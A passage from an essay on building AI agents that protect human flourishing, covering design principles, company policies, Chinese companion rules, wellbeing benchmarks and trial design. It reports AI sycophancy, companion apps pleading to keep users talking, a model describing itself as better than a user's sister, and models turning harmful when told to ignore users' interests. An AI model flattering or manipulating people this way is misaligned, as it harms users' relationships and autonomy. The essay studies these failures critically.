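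4. Let users set and revise the aim. A company's idea of a good friendship is likely to be a poor stand-in for Mara's, and people in the goal-writing experiment cared much more about goals they had written themselves. OpenAI takes a similar line in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Letting users revise the aim gives little protection if the agent has gradually changed what they want. Keeping Mara's original request, in her own words, would help her notice.

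5. Keep the purpose open to view without announcing it in the moment. A hidden purpose can deceive people, but an announced one draws their attention to the goal. Published documents like the Model Spec manage both, since users can read them at any time and they rarely come up in conversation. Aron's experiment and Etkin's pedometers support the two halves of this principle. The weakness is that a purpose nobody reads about is hidden in practice, and Mara's friends may not know there is anything to read.

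6. Leave chosen difficulty alone. Games and some projects lose their point when an agent removes the struggle. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies a similar idea to programming. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. The experiment in which people gave up sooner after losing access to AI is some evidence for this. The trouble is that an agent can't easily tell which difficulties a person has chosen. Mara enjoys struggling with a chess endgame and hates struggling with her tax return, and she frowns at both. The agent should ask her once and remember the answer instead of guessing.

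7. Do not train on engagement or in-session mood. Both are poor proxies for a good life, and both are tempting because a company can read them within minutes. The flattering GPT-4o update is an example of what can follow. Companies can state this principle easily, but outsiders have trouble checking whether they follow it, and engagement can return under another name.

Most of the evidence for these principles comes from studies of other subjects, such as step counts, coffee breaks and code. The case for combining them in one agent therefore rests largely on reasoning, and a designer should be ready to drop any principle that turns out not to help.

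### Making flourishing the target

*Positive Alignment*, from May 2026, argues for a more ambitious approach, in which developers build flourishing into their data, training and tests. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare AI safety research with twentieth-century psychology, which focused on illness and so could not explain what makes a life go well. An AI model can obey every prohibition and still flatter people or distract them, and lists of prohibitions become harder to complete as agents act in more kinds of situation.

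They recognize the danger of paternalism. They distinguish consented guidance, where users authorize a system to help them act on their deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else defines those goals. They would also let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

They are less clear about how hard a system should push. They mention "maximizing human flourishing" in their abstract, although they also warn about a single objective. The two may be compatible if flourishing has many parts and each user decides how to balance them. But a user's consent settles only who chooses the aim. If Mara freely authorized an agent to deepen her friendships, her friends would still get messages engineered by software.

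Laukkonen and colleagues also compare a good AI system to a physician, who promotes health as well as treating disease. The comparison works for sleep, because a doctor can aim at people's health without harming it, but it works less well for friendship. Elsewhere they ask for methods that support the conditions under which people and communities thrive, which seems a much safer instruction for friendship.

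In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning institutions along with AI, using "thick models of value". Laukkonen and colleagues describe these models as representing practices, roles and institutional norms, not just preferences. A model of Mara's preferences might record that she likes warm replies, while a thick model could also record that when someone's mother is ill, people expect friends to write their own messages.

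This would address a weakness of preference data. Somebody would still have to decide whose norms to include, because in some families a friend is supposed to send a card and in others to turn up with food. The attention to institutions also seems right, because even an agent that understood friendship very well would be under pressure to keep Mara talking if its company earned money from every hour she used it.

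### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim at

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution comes close to several of the seven principles. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude does them good and not from compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares whether the person has other support.

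The constitution also says that people should leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off". This is a reasonable hope, but a developer who measured it at the end of each conversation would be measuring people's mood at that moment. If Mara has been unfair to her sister, a good friend might tell her so and leave her feeling worse that evening.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than answer it for them.

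But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This measure is reasonable for help with spreadsheets but risky for emotional support, as the three-week experiment with sycophantic chatbots suggests. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing, but the best result for a lonely user might be to make friends and cancel their subscription.

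OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganizes the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Most of the goods on Mara's list require that ability.

The companies give their models different relationships to the larger aim. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models are supposed to follow a chain of instructions instead, which resembles a self-effacing aim. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to come from real care for people's flourishing, which is closer to the character of Railton's Juan.

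Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character. He regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance about loving humanity and being curious, and thinks OpenAI mistook that guidance for a matter of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. That would be a serious gap for Mara's agent, which has to decide how much help with a message is too much.

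Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Anthropic admits something similar about Claude and says that its constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models. It also acknowledges that a company's business incentives might lead its AI system to exploit people's emotions. Publishing an aim doesn't remove those incentives, but it helps critics hold the company to that aim.

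### Laws that limit what companions are for

China has gone further by restricting the purposes for which companies may design AI companions. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They bar providers from designing services that replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* noted in January that the draft already contained this limit.

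A company's purpose is hard to prove. A provider could say that it designed a companion to comfort people and still keep whichever version people used longest. Other parts of the rules are easier to check. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation to keep them there, which would rule out the pleading that De Freitas found in companion apps. Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

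The fines are small, at most about $15,000 in serious cases and about $30,000 when a violation harms someone's life or health, though regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service. The rules exclude work assistants and other services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. Mara's scheduling agent would probably be exempt at first, but it might be hard to say when it had become a companion.

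*价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"; Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin says the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool. Users decide how far a relationship with it goes and are responsible for the results, and the law intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide and self-harm. If so, neither state limits what a company may design a companion to achieve.

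Both approaches have obvious drawbacks. The American one relies on users to judge a product that its maker can keep adjusting to hold their attention. The Chinese one lets the state decide which relationships count as real, and the same rules forbid companions to produce content that violates "socialist core values" or undermines national unity. A narrower law could adopt only the requirement to let people leave.

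### When conditions become targets

Conditions are often easier to count than the goods they support, so a developer can easily turn them into another score to maximize. An agent that maximized Mara's free evenings might cancel her choir practice, and one that maximized introductions might introduce her to 40 strangers.

Designers can reduce this risk by asking for enough of a condition instead of as much as possible. If Mara tells her agent to keep two evenings a week free, then once it has found two, it has no reason to keep searching or to interfere with the choir. Free evenings are also a fairly reliable measure, because an evening is free however the agent arranged it. Warm replies are a less reliable measure because they may not reflect any warmth.

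An agent that protects Mara's evenings but not her chances of promotion is not neutral about how she should live. Aiming only to preserve her choices wouldn't make it neutral, because it would still have to decide which choices matter. Mara should therefore pick the conditions herself, though she may pick badly. For instance, she may protect two evenings a week when her problem is that she is too nervous to ring anyone.

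### When holding back does harm

The more serious objection is that the conditions are out of reach for some people. If a housebound man of 85 has outlived his friends and talks to an AI companion every night, telling him to ring someone would be cruel. People in some studies felt less lonely right after chatting with a companion, and that relief may be worth having for him even if it doesn't last.

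Illness can also call for direct help. Surviving a crisis is not a by-product good, so a system can aim at it directly without undermining it. Anthropic says Claude should respond with compassion to someone who has thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and point them to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends or family. Latham & Watkins reports that the Chinese rules go further by requiring a provider to notify a user's guardian or emergency contact when it detects a threat to the user's life.

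General efforts to reduce dependence carry more risk. OpenAI has added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. This is sensible to check, but a company that trained hard to lower the score might produce a model that is cold towards people who have nobody else. Anthropic's constitution allows a business that uses Claude to tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if people ask. An airline could reasonably do this, but the rule would be hard on a frightened passenger. Anthropic does recognize the general problem, and says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

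How far a system holds back should therefore depend on what other company the person has. Mara has friends, so a night with an AI companion may take the place of a conversation with one of them. The housebound man gives up much less. His companion can talk to him every night and still mention that a local charity sends visitors, as long as it accepts his answer.

People who are ill may also be unable to ask for help, and that is when acting only on request does the most harm. While she is well, Mara could tell her agent that if she cancels everything for three weeks, it may ring her sister. The agent would then act without a new request, but on a decision Mara had made herself.

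### Mara's agent, good by good

Sleep needs the least redesign. The agent can keep aiming at it directly, showing its measurements only if Mara asks for them. The one exception is that the lights should stay on if she is deep in conversation with a friend at midnight.

To support Mara's friendships, the agent keeps two evenings a week free and never fills them. It tells her when a friend has had bad news and, if she doesn't know what to say, helps her think about what to write. It may suggest people she might like to meet, but it leaves her to contact them. It doesn't rank her friends or cancel on one of them for a better offer. If she sees nobody for six weeks, it asks whether she would like some help, but it doesn't schedule social events to meet a quota. A short page in her settings lists everything it does that affects her friends, in words she could show them without embarrassment.

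If she talks to the agent at two in the morning about her friend's dying mother, it listens and doesn't push her to call someone who is asleep. The next day it can offer to clear her afternoon so she can visit. If she says goodbye, it doesn't try to keep her talking.

The agent should do very little about Mara's chess evenings. She asked to enjoy them as much as she used to, so it should begin by asking what has changed. Perhaps a weekly call now ends ten minutes before the game and she arrives tired, or her neighbour has become so much stronger that she no longer has a chance. The agent can move the call. It can also mention that the neighbour could start without a rook, and leave the two of them to discuss it. It should stay silent during the game and analyse her moves afterwards only if she asks.

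For purpose, the agent gives Mara the written questions and keeps her answers as she wrote them. If she decides she wants to be useful nearby, it finds out who needs help. It might learn that the food bank has enough people to pack boxes but is short of drivers, and it should tell her so even if she was looking forward to packing. It keeps her Saturdays clear and never asks her to rate how meaningful they were. If she gives up after three weeks, it takes the food bank off her calendar without reminding her why she signed up.

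## Testing whether a deployed system leaves the good intact

Mara's agent might follow all of this advice and still leave her with weaker friendships, so its developers would need a way to find out. Asking her every day how close she feels to her friends might lower her answers, just as listeners who kept reporting their happiness during a piece of music ended up reporting less of it.

### Estimating what the questions do

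Outside the laboratory, the effect of asking seems small for most people. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, randomly assigned 313 students to report their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. Mood did not drift up or down in either group, though students in both groups became surer of how they felt. The study could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations. It also had no group that was never asked, so it would not have revealed any immediate harm that reporting three times a day was enough to cause.

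Most of the earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues review found no change in positive emotions either. In one exception, people with low levels of depression or neuroticism became happier when researchers asked them often, while people with high levels became happier when asked rarely. An average effect of zero could therefore hide harm to unhappy people, who may be the most likely to want an agent's help.

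Researchers can deal with this by randomizing how often they ask. Suppose everyone in a six-month trial answers the same friendship questionnaire at the end, scored out of ten. Until then, the researchers ask a random half of each group about their friendships every day and the other half once a month. The results (invented here) might look like this:

| | Asked monthly | Asked daily | Effect of asking more often |
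|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 6.8 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| With the agent | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

Researchers who asked everyone daily would conclude that the agent had lowered the score by 0.1. Among people asked monthly, which is closer to ordinary life, the agent raised it by 0.2. If daily questions had lowered scores equally with and without the agent, they would not have distorted the comparison. But an agent may make people more sensitive to being asked, and researchers can't detect this unless they vary how often they ask.

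Daily questions on any topic also interrupt people. To separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the topic, researchers could copy De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), who, in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, had 90 people report only positive emotions, only negative emotions or only non-emotional states for a week. According to *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Well-Being*, a review, researchers in such studies ask questions an average of five times a day for about 13 days. That frequency makes sense for moods, which can change within hours, but friendships change slowly enough for a monthly question.

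### Benchmarks that grade replies

Most existing evaluations avoid the problem by testing the AI model instead of its users. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, in which models answer 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 69% of the questions have a fixed right answer. Those on relationships come from a sociology test and a practice exam for family therapists, so a model can earn marks for relationships by knowing sociology.

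Other language models, acting as experts, grade the free-text answers on criteria such as whether the advice is actionable. An answer that defers or doesn't respond to the question gets the minimum score, as a harmful one does. This could penalize the restraint that by-product goods seem to need. If Mara asked for a message to her friend and the model helped her write her own, a judge might treat that as not responding to the question.

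Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores with a geometric mean to expose weak areas. The best of the first 28 models they tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 despite scoring only 43 for faith. An ordinary average would have been about 73, so the geometric mean made little difference.

Scores have risen since then, but some results are unstable. Gloo (2026), the company behind the benchmark, tested 36 models in June, and the best scored 83 or 84. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% in December to 37% in June, although Gloo kept the configuration the same. Gloo says that the models it uses as judges may change without notice, but that can't explain the fall on fixed-answer questions. A developer comparing two versions of Mara's agent could easily mistake a shift like this for a real difference between them.

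HumaneBench tests how easily instructions can undo a model's good behaviour. The organization Building Humane Technology gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tested the models with ordinary instructions, with instructions to follow eight humane principles, and with instructions to disregard those principles (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria under ordinary instructions. Ten turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore people's interests, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. This matters because a company that builds a companion on someone else's model writes its own instructions.

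*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) grades whole conversations. Ten models held 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users, and a language model judged the results. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. They passed only 1.7% of the tests for not inviting the user to keep talking.

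Human experts often disagreed when they reviewed conversations for four of the measures taken from HumaneBench. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the measure, and agreed least about whether a model was helping someone to learn.

In one conversation, a simulated user complained that her sister had answered her worries about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The problem with that reply is easy to see, but because the user and her sister were not real, we can't tell whether a real user would have stopped ringing her sister. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for people's agency does not show that users become more autonomous. HumaneBench's founder, Erika Anderson, likewise writes in *The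 measurement problem we can't ignore* that benchmarks "don't show actual human impact".

### What a good answer can displace

Even a faultless reply can leave the user worse off in some way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services.

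Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and that group had more in-person contact. They did not spend detectably more or less time working. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. A judge would give full marks to a good recipe from an AI, because the recipe doesn't show that it replaced a phone call to a relative.

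The result is not conclusive. Everyone knew which group they were in, and Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or general wellbeing. A larger share of the one-day group also dropped out, with 74% completing the last survey of the main study compared with 86% of the two-week group, though the estimates were similar after adjusting for this. But the finding gives Mara's developers a reason to test the agent's errands as well as its help with friendship.

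### A trial of Mara's agent

The developers could recruit people who, like Mara, want help with friendships and a hobby and have never had such an agent. They would randomly assign them to three groups:

- No agent, with the promise of one when the trial ends.
- An undirected agent, which runs errands on request but has no instructions about friendship or hobbies.
- The directed agent, which keeps evenings free, passes on friends' news and follows the rest of the design.

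The first group is necessary because people often improve without effective help. In *Strengths-based positive psychology interventions*, an online trial, average happiness over six months rose from 3.09 to 3.16 among people doing a placebo exercise and from 3.01 to 3.13 among people working on their greatest strengths. Without the placebo group, the researchers could have credited the strengths exercise with the whole gain of 0.12, which was only about 0.05 more than the placebo group's gain.

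The undirected agent lets the developers separate the effect of the aim from the effect of having an agent at all. If both agents left people seeing less of their friends, the errands would be the likely cause. To test the by-product claim, the developers could add a fourth group whose agent tries to maximize a friendship score. If that agent did worse than the one that only provided conditions, that would be evidence that direct pursuit does harm, though a score that measures friendship badly could produce the same result.

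Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers should ask each one to name three friends and get the friends' consent to two short interviews. If they waited until the end, Mara might name only the friends the agent had kept her in touch with. The researchers would ask the friends how often they hear from her, whether she seems interested in them and whether they would call her in a crisis. They would not tell the friends which group she was in, although she might tell them herself.

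Most of the other outcomes should also come from outside the app. A diary kept for one week in every eight could record time with friends and who suggested each meeting. The main outcome might be how often Mara contacts a friend without a prompt from software. The researchers should choose it in advance, because testing 20 outcomes at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, even if the agent had no effect.

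After six months, the researchers would withdraw the agent from a random half of its users, with fair warning, and follow everyone for another six. Suppose Mara saw friends three times a month before the trial and five times with the agent. If she still sees them five times a month without it, she has probably formed a habit or made closer friends. If she goes back to three, the extra visits depended on the agent, but it did no lasting damage. If she drops to one while people who never had an agent stay at three, it has probably weakened something she used to do for herself. The same test works for a hobby, since the researchers can check whether she still turns up for chess. They should not withdraw an AI companion from someone who has nobody else to talk to.

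Before answering the last questionnaire, a random half of the participants would read a full account of what the agent had done. The other half would read it afterwards. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the benefit remains after disclosure. With everyone's agreement, the researchers could do the same for the friends.

### How many people the trial needs

The number depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, it is approximately:

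n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives an agent with no effect a one-in-twenty chance of seeming to have one. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
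|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Halving the effect a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average would score higher about 53% of the time. But the effect is about as large as the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, and it would matter across millions of users.

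These figures count only the people who must finish the study. If 20% drop out, as in that study, each group has to start with about 1,960 people. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their Character.AI users again after about a year. At that rate, each group would need about 4,230 people, or nearly 12,700 for three groups. The withdrawal test needs even more people, because each half of the agent's users has to be large enough by itself. Testing whether daily questions change the agent's effect would take about four times as many people as detecting an agent effect of the same size.

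Adjusting for people's starting scores cuts the number needed by about half, to 800 per group, if those scores correlate at 0.7 with their scores at the end. Asking the same people several times also helps. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3 but detected one of 0.10, partly because they had several answers from each person. An effect that is only just statistically significant is more likely to be an overestimate, though, so planning a smaller trial around it would be unwise.

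Friends who join the same trial also complicate it, because an extra evening for Mara is an extra evening for whoever she meets. The researchers could recruit people who don't know one another, or assign whole circles of friends together. If they assigned circles of five whose members' outcomes correlate at 0.1, they would need 40% more people than if they assigned people individually.

Showing that the agent has left friendship intact also takes a large trial. With 80 people per group and an estimated effect of zero, the 95% confidence interval would include harms of up to 0.31 standard deviations. With 1,570 per group, it would exclude any harm greater than 0.07. The developers should therefore decide beforehand how much harm they would tolerate, and call the agent safe only if the interval excludes anything worse.

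### Signs of failure

| Result | Likely explanation | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|
| People say they feel closer to their friends but contact them less without a prompt | The agent has taken over something they should do themselves | Pass on friends' news, but stop suggesting messages and dates |
| People rate their friendships lower after learning what the agent did | Some of the benefit depended on their not knowing | Drop the steps they object to, or get their agreement first |
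| People who lose the agent end up worse off than people who never had it | They have lost a habit or a skill | Hand tasks back early and let people practise them |
| The agent does harm only when researchers ask people often | The agent makes people judge their friendships more | Remove scores and check-ins |
| Both agents do worse than no agent | Errands have replaced contact with other people | Do fewer errands, and sometimes suggest asking a friend |

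Each result could have a harmless explanation, so the developers should check before changing anything. If the agent keeps Thursdays free, Mara no longer has to ring her neighbour to arrange chess, so she will make fewer unprompted calls even if the friendship is thriving. The neighbour's interview would help show whether the friendship is thriving.

Disclosure can upset people simply because it surprises them. The researchers should repeat the question a month later. If the ratings have recovered, the agent may only need to explain itself sooner. The first weeks after withdrawal are also a poor guide, because people are clumsy for a while after losing any useful tool.

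A decline after withdrawal also matters more for some goods than for others. If Mara stops ringing her friends once the agent has gone, it probably did little to strengthen her friendships in a lasting way. If she sleeps worse, she may just need the agent to keep dimming the lights, in the same way that she needs her thick curtains.
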